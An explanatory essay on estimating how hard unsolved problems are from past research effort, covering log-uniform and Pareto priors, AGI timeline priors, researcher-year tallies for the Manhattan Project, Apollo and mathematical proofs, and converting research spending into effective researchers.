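# Measuring past research effort to estimate how hard unsolved problems are

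## Why an estimate of difficulty needs a measure of past effort

Funders and forecasters often have to judge how hard an unsolved problem is before anyone understands it well enough to plan a solution. One way is to add up the work people have already put into the problem, look at how much work solved problems took, and use both to estimate a range for the work remaining. People have applied this method to fusion power and artificial intelligence, among other things.

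A fusion reactor forces light atoms together under extreme heat and pressure to release energy. Reactors are still experimental. Cyprus Mail's *Global fusion energy investments hit record $4.48 billion* (2026) reports that engineers have yet to sustain the reaction so that a plant generates more power than it takes in, or to develop materials that can withstand constant neutron bombardment. Companies in the industry expect to produce power in the early 2030s, and they may be right. But the amount of work remaining is much harder to predict than the cost of an expensive but straightforward project, such as buying every child a laptop. An outsider can at least find out how much work has gone in so far, which helps in estimating how much remains.

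### The threshold model

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2014) proposes a deliberately simple model. Each problem has a difficulty D, and people solve it completely once they have spent D units of resources on it, and not at all before. If we knew D, a graph of success against effort would show a single step. Because we don't, we can only graph the probability of success, which rises gradually with effort in a way that depends on what we believe about D.

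He meant the model for problems that need solving only once and whose difficulty people cannot guess even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test, he suggested that for any value X, we should put at most a 30% chance on D lying between X and 10X. Proofreading a long book fails the test, because anyone who has proofread a few pages can predict how much effort the rest will take.

For beliefs as vague as this he recommended a log-uniform prior: a starting belief that gives every doubling of effort, between a lower bound x and an upper bound y, the same chance of containing D. The lower bound is the point at which the problem could first plausibly yield, and the upper bound is the largest difficulty the estimator allows for. If we plot this belief on a logarithmic axis we get a rectangular box of width ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that people succeed by the time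 total effort reaches z is the share of the box to the left of z:

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Now suppose that people have spent z and failed. D must be larger than z, so we throw away the part of the box to the left of z and rescale what remains, which has width ln(y/z). The chance of success by some later total z′ is then the share of the remaining box that lies between z and z′:

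chance of success by z′, given failure up to z = ln(z′/z) / ln(y/z)

Once the effort so far, z, exceeds the lower bound x, the least effort that might have solved the problem, the estimate depends only on z and the upper bound y. For one more unit of effort, the formula reduces to 1/(z × ln(y/z)).

Suppose x is 100 researcher-years and y is 1,000,000, where a researcher-year is one person doing research full time for one year. That range covers four factors of ten, each with a 25% chance of containing the solution, so it passes the 30% test. Before any work begins, the chance of success by 10,000 researcher-years is ln(100)/ln(10,000), or 50%. If people do that much work and fail, the chance that another 10,000 researcher-years will solve the problem is ln(2)/ln(100), or about 15%. The chance of success by a total of 100,000, ten times the effort to date, is 50%. The next researcher-year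 has about a 1 in 46,000 chance of solving the problem.

The upper bound is a guess, and people could reasonably disagree about it by large factors. This matters less than one might expect:

| Upper bound, as a multiple of effort so far | Chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds | Effort at which the chance reaches 50%, as a multiple of effort so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 15% | 10 |
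| 1,000 | 10% | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 1,000 |

From the first row to the last, the upper bound rises by a factor of 100,000, but the chance for the next doubling falls by a factor of only six. The right-hand column is much more sensitive to the upper bound, which matters for anyone who wants a single figure for D.

An error in the count of past effort matters much more than an error in the upper bound. A doubling means another 10,000 researcher-years only if the count of 10,000 is right. If the true total is 1,000, one extra researcher-year has about 1 chance in 6,900 of success, nearly seven times the original figure. A tenfold error in the upper bound, from 1,000,000 to 10,000,000, changes the original figure by a factor of only 1.5. The estimated chance is roughly inversely proportional to past effort but depends on the guessed upper bound only through a logarithm, which is the main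 reason an estimate of difficulty needs a careful measure of past effort.

Cotton-Barratt (2014) drew much the same lesson for funders in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. He estimated the benefit of an extra dollar of research as roughly B × p / (R × ln(y/z)), where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, z is the total effort to date and p is the chance of success by the time total effort reaches y. For fusion, he used R = $5 billion, B = $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success within 100 times the effort to date, and got $22 of benefit per dollar. He offered these inputs as an illustration and asked for better ones. If true spending were $10 billion, the estimate would halve. If the 50% chance applied to 1,000 times the effort to date instead of 100 times, the estimate would fall only to about $14.

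### Doing without an upper bound

An estimator who has no idea of the upper bound can use a Pareto distribution. If we have no idea whether a problem will take ten units of effort or ten million, our beliefs should keep the same shape whatever the size of the unit, which requires a power law such as the Pareto. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, used a Pareto distribution to model when AI researchers would have a clear path to human-level AI. They supported it with dimensional analysis and with Laplace's rule of succession, a classical formula for estimating the chance of an event from its past record.

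After z units of failed effort, the Pareto model puts the chance that D exceeds some larger total z′ at (z/z′)^α, so the chance of success from one more unit is α/z. A smaller shape parameter α gives the distribution a thicker tail, which makes very hard problems more likely. Past effort enters as 1/z, as it does in the log-uniform model, where 1/ln(y/z) takes the place of α.

In the example above, 1/ln(y/z) is 0.22. With α set to 0.22, the Pareto model gives a 14% chance of success in the next doubling of effort, against 15% from the log-uniform prior, so the choice between them hardly matters for the near future. If that doubling fails, the log-uniform chance for the following one rises to 18% and keeps rising to 100% as effort approaches y, while the Pareto chance stays at 14% for every doubling. The chance of success reaches 50% at about 23 times the effort so far under the Pareto model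 and 10 times under the log-uniform prior. Cotton-Barratt preferred the log-uniform prior because people find it easier to introspect about an upper bound than about a shape parameter. That seems right, though people can still estimate the upper bound badly.

### What the model takes for granted

The first of four assumptions here is that each problem has a single threshold, D, and that work short of it achieves nothing. Breaking a problem into parts does not get around this, because nearly all of the difficulty may lie in one part, and progress on the others would then reveal little.

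The model also treats units of effort as interchangeable. Cotton-Barratt knew that resources differ in quality and that researchers get lucky or unlucky. He believed that allowing for this would barely change the expectations, but he gave no evidence and left the point for later work.

Third, failure up to z is evidence that D exceeds z only if somebody would have recognised a solution. A proof of a conjecture or a working power plant is easy to recognise. Success is much less clear for another problem on Cotton-Barratt's list, writing down a concrete description of human values, because two competent judges might disagree about whether someone has already done it.

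Finally, both formulas assume that a solution exists. We can instead assign a probability to this, but we must lower it as failures accumulate. Suppose that in the example we begin 90% sure that the problem is soluble. If it is, there was a 50% chance of solving it by 10,000 researcher-years, and if it is not, failure was certain. After the failure, the probability that it is soluble is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%, and the chance that the next doubling succeeds falls from 15% to 12%. The correction is modest here, but it grows as work moves through the assumed range of difficulty, because continued failure makes it more likely that the problem is impossible.

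Cotton-Barratt listed several cases in which the model breaks down. In one, a project combines a task of unknown difficulty with predictable work that takes 1,000 units. The total can't be below 1,000, and the probability is concentrated just above that. If the unknown part is log-uniform between 10 and 100,000, for example, the total has a 50% chance of falling between 1,010 and 2,000. In another case, a problem has a slow but certain method that takes 100,000 units. Beliefs about its difficulty may then be log-uniform up to about 100,000, with a spike there.

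His third case is more awkward because it concerns fusion itself. The formula gives every extra unit of effort a small positive chance of success, yet we can see enough of the remaining work to be practically certain that an extra $100 today will not give the world fusion power today. He replied that a funder should care instead about how much earlier the solution arrives because of the extra money, and that a short stretch with no chance of success has little effect on this. The reply works when the stretch is short, but for travel to other stars, where success is a long way off on any view, he accepted that either the box is badly wrong or present effort has not yet reached its left-hand edge.

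### Where effort enters the estimate

The calculation uses effort data in two places. One is z, the total effort so far on the open problem. The other is the prior, because the natural source for its bounds x and y, or its shape parameter α, is the record of solved problems and the total effort at which people solved each one. A set of past problems used in this way is called a reference class. Cotton-Barratt hoped that a very broad reference class would supply α.

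*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a later forecast by Davidson, uses both kinds of data. It estimates the chance that researchers will build artificial general intelligence by the end of 2036. Davidson defined this as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and no more expensively. He treated each year since the field began in 1956 as a failed trial. To choose the chance of success in the first year, he looked at reference classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favoured values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central choice.

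With his preferred settings, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is 1/(300 + n), as though people had failed for 300 years before they started. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, and 16 more trials would take place by the end of 2036. The chance that all 16 fail is 363/379, which leaves a 4.2% chance of success. Changing 300 to 100 raises this to 8.9%, and changing it to 1,000 lowers it to 1.5%. If we keep 300 but count failures only from 2000, which gives 20 by the end of 2020, the chance is 4.8%.

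In this case the estimate depends mostly on the reference class and hardly at all on the history of failure, because 64 is small compared with 300. (The history matters more in some units. Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years roughly doubles Davidson's central figure.) With 3,000 failures, the history would matter more than the reference class. The chance per trial would be close to 1/n, which is the Pareto formula with α = 1, and the estimator's initial belief would hardly matter. How much care each kind of data deserves therefore depends on their relative sizes, which we can compare only if both are in the same unit.

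Whole fields offer some indirect evidence about how difficulties are spread. If a field contains many problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over several factors of ten, each doubling of resources should yield a similar number of solutions, so an exponentially growing budget should yield steady output. Cotton-Barratt noted that in 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher described this pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries, and that new drug approvals in the United States look similar. I would not rely too heavily on this evidence, because Cotton-Barratt also cautioned that drug approvals may have stayed flat for other reasons, and he expected the approximation to fail near the beginning and end of a field.

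### Stock, flow and the researcher-year

Cumulative effort is a stock, the total up to a given date, but reports about research mostly give a flow, the effort in one year. The fusion industry publishes both. World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* put the total that fusion companies had raised by 2025 at $9.766 billion. Its *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026) reported that the companies had raised another $4.48 billion over the following year, bringing the stock to $14.24 billion.

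Using that stock as z would be a mistake. It counts money that has been raised but not yet spent, and the survey behind it covers only companies, so it omits the decades of government research that came before them. Leaving out that research has a large effect on the estimate. If the upper bound is 100 times the 2025 stock, the log-uniform formula gives an 8% chance that one year's fundraising of $4.48 billion, which increased the stock by 46%, would solve the problem. If we add $100 billion to the stock for earlier public research, a figure chosen only for illustration, and again set the upper bound at 100 times the stock, the chance falls to 0.9%.

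When nobody has published an estimate of the total past effort on a problem, we can sometimes calculate it from the yearly effort. Cotton-Barratt showed that if yearly effort has grown at a steady rate f, the total to date is R/(1 − 1/(1+f)), where R is the current year's effort. The total is 11 times the current year's effort at 10% growth, and 21 times at 5%. In a field growing at 10%, the 10,000 researcher-years in the earlier example would correspond to about 909 researchers now. Total effort also grows by 10% a year, so each year covers an equal share of the logarithmic axis, ln(1.1)/ln(100), or 2.1%. Seen from today, each of the next 48 years therefore has a 2.1% chance of bringing the solution. If the problem is still unsolved after 24 years, the chance of solving it in the next year will have risen to about 4%.

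For a problem with a deadline, a third total matters, the effort that people will have spent by the time they need the answer. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used rough inputs from a handful of colleagues to compare safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at its arriving in 20 to 70 years. When he assumed that extra work now would leave later work unchanged, the relevant quantity was the total by the deadline, and work on the early case came out about three times as valuable. When he instead assumed that extra work now would attract more work in proportion, the relevant quantity was the total to date, and work on the later case came out 1.5 times as valuable. The colleagues' guesses varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of the two totals by the deadline, so the results are not very reliable.

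A stock of research effort is commonly measured in money or in researcher-years. Counting researcher-years requires knowing how much of each person's time goes into research. OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international handbook for research statistics, defines the full-time equivalent, or FTE, as the hours a person spends on research in a period divided by the hours conventionally worked in it. By convention nobody can exceed one FTE in a year, however long their working week. A full-time researcher, a professor who gives half her time to research and a consultant who gives a fifth of his make a headcount of three but only 1.7 FTE, and over four years they supply 6.8 researcher-years. OECD asks statisticians to collect both headcount and FTE. Counting only people whose main job is research would understate the effort, and counting everyone who does any research would overstate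 it. For anyone below 0.1 FTE, about 20 working days a year, statisticians need to check whether the contribution is significant.

Headcounts at private fusion companies give a rough first estimate of past effort. SolarQuarter (2026) gives the companies' direct workforce as 5,606 in 2026, 4,607 in 2025 and just over 1,000 in 2021. The Engineer's *Private fusion attracting investment and boosting jobs* gives over 4,000 for 2024, some 1,000 more than in 2023. If we guess 2,000 for 2022, the missing year, and count each employee as one year of work per year, the total for the six years is roughly 20,000 employee-years, half of them from 2025 and 2026. Part of the growth may be due to better coverage, because the survey included 45 companies in 2024 and 56 in 2026. The headcounts also include employees of every kind, so the number of researcher-years must be smaller, but we can't tell from these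 figures by how much.

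## Counting years and researchers on problems that were solved

The fusion companies' headcounts cover all employees, not just researchers, and so do the records of most large projects that succeeded. Historians can usually say when work on a solved problem began and ended, and often how many people an employer had. The threshold model needs researcher-years, which hardly anyone records, so an estimator has to work them out from other figures.

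### Years, heads and researcher-years

Calendar years are the easiest to count, because they need only two dates. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists such dates for mathematical conjectures, which are claims that mathematicians believe but have not proved. The Adams conjecture was stated in 1963, and Daniel Quillen settled it eight years later, in 1971. The Heawood conjecture, about how many colours a map needs on a surface with holes, such as a doughnut, was stated in 1890, and Gerhard Ringel and John Youngs proved it in 1968. It lasted nearly ten times as long, but that doesn't make it ten times as hard, because the dates don't include how many people worked on each problem, and ten times as many may have worked on the Adams conjecture.

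Counts of people are easy to misread, because a headcount on a given date is neither a full-time equivalent (FTE) nor a total in researcher-years. For example, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to show that the American wartime programme to build the first atomic bombs had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944 but made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. The gap comes from turnover, which averaged 20% a month among construction workers at the Hanford site in Washington State. The number of hires is at best a count of different people, some of whom stayed only a few weeks.

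Payroll counts are therefore useful only when combined with a measure of time. Even then, they include only people the employer paid directly, grouped into categories that suit the employer. When NASA changed its occupational codes in 1961, its count of "general" scientists and engineers fell from 1,347 to 312 in six months, while its total number of scientists and engineers rose.

Pure research often has no payroll to count researchers from, only a list of authors. The list omits people who tried and failed, although the threshold model counts their work too. The list also doesn't show whether an author spent two months on the problem or a whole career.

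### Why recent work dominates a growing field

When no staff records go back far enough, a continuous version of Cotton-Barratt's yearly formula gives the stock from the present flow. Suppose a field now supplies L researcher-years a year and has grown at a steady continuous rate g. The flow t years ago was L × e^(−gt), and adding this up over the whole past gives

z = L/g

A field that now has 1,000 researchers has accumulated 25,000 researcher-years if it has grown at 4% a year, but only 5,000 if it has grown at 20%.

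The share of the stock contributed in the last T years is 1 − e^(−gT). At 4% growth, the last ten years account for 33% of all the work, and half of it dates from the last 17 years. At 20% growth, the last ten years account for 86%, and half the work is less than three and a half years old. In a field growing that fast, poor records of the distant past matter little, but any error in the current headcount makes the stock wrong by the same proportion. An error in the growth rate matters just as much. If the field growing at 4% had really grown at 3%, its stock would be 33,000.

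The formula also depends on the growth having been steady, and large projects rarely grow that way.

### The Manhattan Project

According to the official personnel history by the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the project, construction employed about 90,000 workers in April 1944 and 46,726 at the end of that year. Operations and research staff, counted together, reached 68,928 in May 1945. If we assume that both groups started from zero at the beginning of 1943 and changed at a steady rate between the known figures, construction took about 126,000 employee-years by mid-August 1945, and operations and research took about 99,000.

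Wellerstein's hiring figures can be used to check the total of 225,000 employee-years. He estimated that the project had made some 485,000 hires by August 1945, and he made his numbers fit by assuming that it replaced about 17% of its staff each month. Subtracting the people still employed at the end, about 92,000 on the straight-line figures, leaves 393,000 replacements. At 17% a month, that implies 2.3 million employee-months, or 193,000 employee-years, which is close enough to 225,000 for this purpose. On the lower total, the average hire stayed about five months.

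Very few of these people were researchers. Most of the operations staff ran the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand people at most. If its staff rose steadily to 2,000 between spring 1943 and August 1945, they worked about 2,300 employee-years, which can serve as a low estimate of the research effort. This estimate includes some staff who were not researchers but leaves out the university laboratories in Chicago, New York and Berkeley.

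As a high estimate, we can guess that one in ten of the operations and research staff did research, which brings the total to about 12,000. This implies nearly 7,000 researchers outside Los Alamos in May 1945. That seems possible, since the Army alone had selected more than 3,600 scientific and technical men for the project by August 1945, though many must have been technicians. On either estimate, researchers supplied between 1% and 6% of the labour.

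Whether the other 94% or more counts depends on the boundary rule, which states what work counts as effort on a problem. The plant builders count if the problem was to have a bomb by 1945, because the designers could not have built one without the plants' output, but not if it was only to design a bomb that would work. The design definition is usually the right one for comparison with an open research problem. The two definitions give such different totals that an estimator has to choose between them before looking at the numbers.

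### Apollo

Apollo, NASA's programme to land people on the Moon, has better records, but they cover only part of the workforce. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) gives the number of scientists and engineers on NASA's own staff every six months. The number rose from 5,765 in June 1961, a month after President Kennedy set the goal, to 14,221 in June 1968. Averaging each pair of neighbouring counts, and assuming the number stayed the same after June 1968, gives about 96,000 researcher-years by the landing in July 1969. Apollo never took more than 60% of NASA's effort, so its share was at most 58,000.

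A count of NASA's own employees can serve as the low figure for the Apollo workforce, because contractors did most of the work. By 1962 about 90% of NASA's spending went on outside goods and services. The law required NASA to report accurately on its employees, but Van Nimmen and colleagues explain that figures for contractors' staff were not available until someone developed a system for reporting them. According to NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, the workforce at its peak consisted of 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 in NASA's centres and 10,000 in universities.

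Most of these 433,000 people were not scientists or engineers. In the mid-1960s NASA's own employees made up between 15% and 21% of the scientists and engineers on its programmes, which implies a total of 67,000 to 92,000 scientists and engineers, at most about a fifth of the workforce. If NASA's share was 15.3% throughout, the lowest on record, Apollo took about 380,000 researcher-years, which is a high estimate. Researchers made up a far larger share of the workforce than in the Manhattan Project, partly because the Apollo count includes engineers who designed and tested hardware. The Manhattan count may well leave out people who did similar work at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

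NASA's staff counts are also a good test of L/g. Adding up the half-yearly counts from the agency's first day, 1 October 1958, gives about 93,000 researcher-years by June 1968. The number of scientists and engineers grew by an average of 17% a year over that period, so L/g gives 82,000, a fair approximation. But growth had slowed to 2.3% a year by the end. Someone with only the last three years of data would divide an L of 14,221 by 0.023 and get more than 600,000.

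### Two results in mathematics

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all other finite groups, and mathematicians have proved a theorem that lists them all. The proof takes up more than 10,000 pages in 500 papers by more than 100 mathematicians, according to the Abel Prize website's account for general readers (2008). The work began after Richard Brauer proposed a strategy in 1954, and Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort, dated its completion to February 1981.

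The 500 papers in the classification of finite simple groups average about 20 pages. If each took one researcher-year, including false starts, the total is 500 researcher-years. If 100 mathematicians had worked on nothing else for all 27 years, it would be 2,700. The higher figure overstates their time, since most of them also taught students and proved other theorems, but it allows for people who never appeared as authors and work that never reached a journal. Solomon recalls in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* that some of the articles in the proof cited others that were never published.

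Long proofs of this kind can lead to double counting. Kang and colleagues list the Burnside conjecture, which Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1962, as a separate problem that took 60 years. Their proof was also an early step in the classification, so an estimator who included both problems in a reference class would count Feit and Thompson's work twice.

The effort spent on Fermat's Last Theorem is much harder to tally. The theorem states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994 after about eight years of work, the last of them partly with Richard Taylor. Counting only Wiles and Taylor gives a low figure of about nine researcher-years. The high figure is hard to estimate because there is no payroll to count from, and most of the people who tried and failed left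 no paper. If we guess that the equivalent of 20 people were working on it full time by the end, after growth of 2% a year, L/g gives 1,000 researcher-years. That could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

Both figures leave out a lot of number theory that people developed for other reasons. Physics World describes the proof as Wiles's life's work and credits him with developing many new tools for it, but he also built on earlier work.

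| Problem | Calendar years | Low figure, researcher-years | High figure, researcher-years | What the high figure adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 3 (1942–1945) | 2,300 | 12,000 | Researchers outside Los Alamos |
| Apollo | 8 (1961–1969) | 58,000 | 380,000 | Contractors' and universities' scientists and engineers |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 27 (1954–1981) | 500 | 2,700 | Full-time work by 100 people for the whole period |
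| Fermat's Last Theorem | 357 (1637–1994) | 9 | 1,000 | Everyone who worked on it before Wiles, at a guess |

Fermat's Last Theorem took by far the most years but probably the least work. For each of the first three problems, the high figure is five to seven times the low one, which is tolerable in a reference class where effort varies by several factors of ten. An error that large in the count of past effort on a single open problem would change its estimated chance of solution by nearly the same factor.

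### How long conjectures stay open

Tallies like these are slow to build, so studies of many problems at once have used calendar years instead. In 2014, AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence for forecasts about AI, gathered conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and resolved. It updated the list in 2020. The results appear in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020), which links to a spreadsheet of the conjectures.

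The group used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to analyze survival times. At each age when someone resolved a conjecture, the estimator takes the conjectures that were still open just before and calculates the fraction that stayed open. It then multiplies these fractions together. A conjecture that is still open after 80 years counts as unsolved for those 80 years and then leaves the calculation. Leaving out the open ones entirely would make conjectures look easier than they are.

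An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely. Such a curve implies that a conjecture has the same chance of being solved each year, no matter how long it has already stood. Here that chance is 0.6% a year, or about 6% over the next decade. The far end of the curve depends on very few conjectures, and the fit left out the last data point, at 750 years, because the spreadsheet function could not handle a value of zero.

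Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, had used the same source in much the same way. They found usable dates for 144 conjectures, of which 60 were closed and 84 open. They settled on an exponential distribution in which an open conjecture has a 1% chance of being closed each year, which gives a half-life of 69 years, well short of 117. They also tried three other distributions but had too little data to distinguish them well.

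Hisano and Sornette's best-known application was to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They put the chance of a solution by 2024 at 41%, which is also what a constant 1% chance per year gives over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But they were writing in 2012, when 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. With a constant yearly chance, the estimate should have covered only the remaining 12 years, which gives about 11%. The problem was still unsolved at the end of 2024.

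The number of mathematicians grew a great deal over the centuries these studies cover, so a constant chance per year of solving a conjecture does not imply a constant chance per researcher-year. How the chance per researcher-year changed depends on how many people worked on each conjecture, which neither study measured.

Suppose effort on a typical conjecture grew at the same rate as the profession, g. Since z = L/g, each year adds g × z units of effort. In the Pareto model from the previous section, each unit has a chance of α/z of solving the problem, so z cancels and the yearly chance is α × g. Steady growth in effort would therefore produce the kind of curve that AI Impacts found. With g at 2%, the half-life of 117 years implies an α of about 0.3 and a 19% chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds. Hisano and Sornette's rate implies an α of 0.5 and a chance of 29%.

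The growing number of mathematicians may have been spread over a growing number of conjectures. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of recorded conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, close to the growth of world population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If attention per conjecture stayed constant, calendar time is a fair measure of effort, and each researcher-year has the same chance of success however many have failed. Difficulties would then follow an exponential distribution, which can put as much as 70% of the probability within a single factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's test allows only 30% for a problem of unknown difficulty.

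I lean towards the first reading for famous conjectures, since fame attracts people, but the dates alone aren't enough to settle it. The sample also consists almost entirely of conjectures that became famous. Bergal lists some distortions this could cause. For instance, people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, and remember hard ones better than easy ones. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list missed many conjectures that were solved within a few decades.

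The recorded end dates can be wrong too. When mathematicians began using language models on problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still listed as open, the models helped mostly through a form of literature search, according to Scientific American. When a search found an existing proof, the problem had been solved years before the list's maintainers realised.

### When to start and stop the count

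The classification of finite simple groups shows how far apart reasonable starting dates can be. Gorenstein counted from Brauer's address in 1954. Solomon traced the hope of a classification to at least the 1890s in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (1995), and called it a 110-year project in *A brief history of the classification of the finite simple groups* (2001). Aschbacher, in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, went back to the beginnings of group theory in the early nineteenth century, which gives the problem a history of more than 150 years.

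The choice of start date changes the number of calendar years by a factor of more than five. It changes the number of researcher-years much less, because few people were at work in the early period. If ten mathematicians had each given half their time to the problem from 1890 to 1954, they would have added 320 researcher-years to a total of between 500 and 2,700. Similarly, starting the NASA count at the agency's foundation, nearly three years before Kennedy's speech, instead of at the speech adds only 11% to the researcher-years of its own staff. This is a good reason to count people wherever the records allow it.

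An estimator could instead count from the date when a workable approach appeared. For Fermat's Last Theorem that was 1986, when Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a wider conjecture about elliptic curves, and Wiles set to work. For the atomic bomb it was December 1938, when nuclear fission was discovered. Such dates suit a history of how people solved a problem but not an estimate of difficulty, because we can identify the workable approach only after it has worked, and we don't yet know whether any current approach to an open problem will. If we count all the effort on the open problem but only the effort after a workable approach appeared on the solved ones, the open problem will look as though it has already resisted far more work than solved problems usually did.

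A better rule is to start counting when someone stated the problem clearly enough that others would have recognised a solution. If people then ignored it for a long time, an estimator who has only calendar years can give a second count from when serious work began, as long as they define serious work the same way for the open problem.

The count should stop when specialists accept a solution, which may be later than its announcement. Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but a referee's questions exposed a gap that he and Taylor closed in 1994, so the count should stop in 1994. The end date for the classification of finite simple groups is less clear. Aschbacher put its completion in the summer of 1980 and Gorenstein in February 1981, but one large case, the quasithin groups, lacked a full published proof until 2004. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in work that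 Solomon calls the culminating accomplishment of the original project. Counting to 2004 makes the problem take 50 years instead of 27, but it adds few researcher-years. Even if both men had worked on the missing case full time for ten years, they would have added only 20. The count should exclude the much longer effort by Gorenstein, Richard Lyons, Solomon and others to rewrite the whole proof in a single series of volumes, because its purpose is to give a cleaner proof of a theorem that specialists already accept.

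## Converting research spending into numbers of researchers

Many research projects have better records of what they cost than of who worked on them. To compare such a project with one measured in researcher-years, an analyst can divide each year's spending by what a typical researcher earned that year. The result is the number of effective researchers, meaning how many researchers could have been hired with that money. A laboratory that spends $10 million in a year when researchers earn $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, whether it employs 100 people or employs 40 and spends the rest on equipment.

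Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) used this measure in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* to argue that research productivity has fallen steeply. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. For the wage, Bloom and colleagues used the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, from a government household survey. They had no such figures for the 1930s, so they extended the series back by assuming that this income changed in proportion to national income per person.

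### Why divide by a wage

Much research spending goes to wages, which usually rise faster than prices. Between 1995 and 2015 the graduate wage rose by 3.3% a year and American consumer prices by 2.2%. A laboratory whose budget only kept up with consumer prices could hire 19% fewer people in 2015 than in 1995.

This reason is weaker when much of the money buys equipment, but Bloom and colleagues have a further argument from the theory of economic growth. Suppose that A is the level of technology, that R is research spending after adjusting for prices, and that each unit of R raises A by a fixed amount, α. If w is the wage, also adjusted for prices, then

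growth rate of A = (α × w/A) × (R/w)

In a steadily growing economy, wages (w) rise in step with technology (A), so w/A stays constant. A constant number of effective researchers, R/w, then produces constant percentage growth as long as research gets no harder. Dividing the growth rate by research spending (R) instead would make research productivity appear to fall as A rose, even if nothing had become harder to discover.

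An example in Clancy's OECD review, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, shows the drawback of this convenient method most clearly. An industry spends $20 million in 1950, when scientists earn $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when they earn $80,000, all adjusted for inflation. Dividing spending by pay gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes on pay, the industry employs 500 scientists in both years. But the other half has grown from $10 million to $40 million, so each scientist has four times as much equipment and material, and the number of effective researchers doesn't reflect this increase.

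That is reasonable for growth theory, because a richer economy gives all its workers more equipment. The threshold model concerns a single problem of fixed difficulty, and the right treatment depends on the kind of work the problem requires. A proof that takes 500 researcher-years of thought takes that many in any decade, so spending on it should be divided by a wage. A physics experiment may need a tunnel of a certain length, which takes about the same amount of concrete in any decade, so a construction price index suits that part of the budget better.

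### Research spending on chips, 1995 to 2015

José Luis Ricón reworked part of Bloom and colleagues' data on computer chips on his blog, Nintil. To separate the work of fitting more transistors onto a chip from the work of designing one, he counted only TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and the companies that supply chipmakers' equipment. Their research spending rose 15.6-fold, from $81.16 million in 1995 to $1,263 million in 2015, while the graduate wage rose 1.92-fold, from $48,450 to $92,898. Dividing spending by the wage gives 1,675 effective researchers in 1995 and about 13,600 in 2015, an 8.1-fold rise.

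He then checked the result by dividing by consumer prices instead. He gave inflation over the period as 55.5% but treated $1 in 1995 as worth about $1.80 in 2015, which would be inflation of 80%. This gave him 8.33-fold growth, and he concluded that the choice hardly mattered. The 55.5% figure is correct. US Inflation Calculator lists average consumer price indexes of 152.4 for 1995 and 237.0 for 2015, so $1 became $1.56. With the correct figure, spending adjusted for consumer prices grew 10-fold, which is 23% more than the growth in effective researchers.

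| What spending is divided by | Rise, 1995–2015 | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 15.6-fold |
| Consumer prices | 1.56-fold | 10.0-fold |
| A research price index rising 2.9% a year | 1.77-fold | 8.8-fold |
| Graduate wage | 1.92-fold | 8.1-fold |
| A wage rising 1% a year faster than the graduate wage | 2.3-fold | 6.7-fold |

The last row allows for the possibility that the average graduate has become less able as more people go to college. The pay of a graduate of constant ability may therefore have risen faster than the average graduate wage. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, tried this adjustment on their own data, which cover many more chip companies. With the ordinary graduate wage, effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Adding 1% a year to wage growth cuts that to about 12-fold, and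 dividing spending by national income per person instead of the wage cuts it to about 11-fold.

The choice of which research to include matters at least as much. When Bloom and colleagues counted each firm's research in proportion to the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, effort rose 8-fold. Their broadest measure, which counted all the research of specialist chip companies, rose 26-fold. For Intel alone, effort rose by a factor of more than 300, mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. Measuring past effort through whichever company leads the field today would overstate growth in the same way.

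Computing a total such as z requires dividing each year's spending by that year's wage before adding up the years. Dividing the 1995 chip spending by the 2015 wage would give 874 researchers instead of 1,675. This undercount grows with the age of the spending, so it makes old problems look easier than they were.

### Price indices made for research

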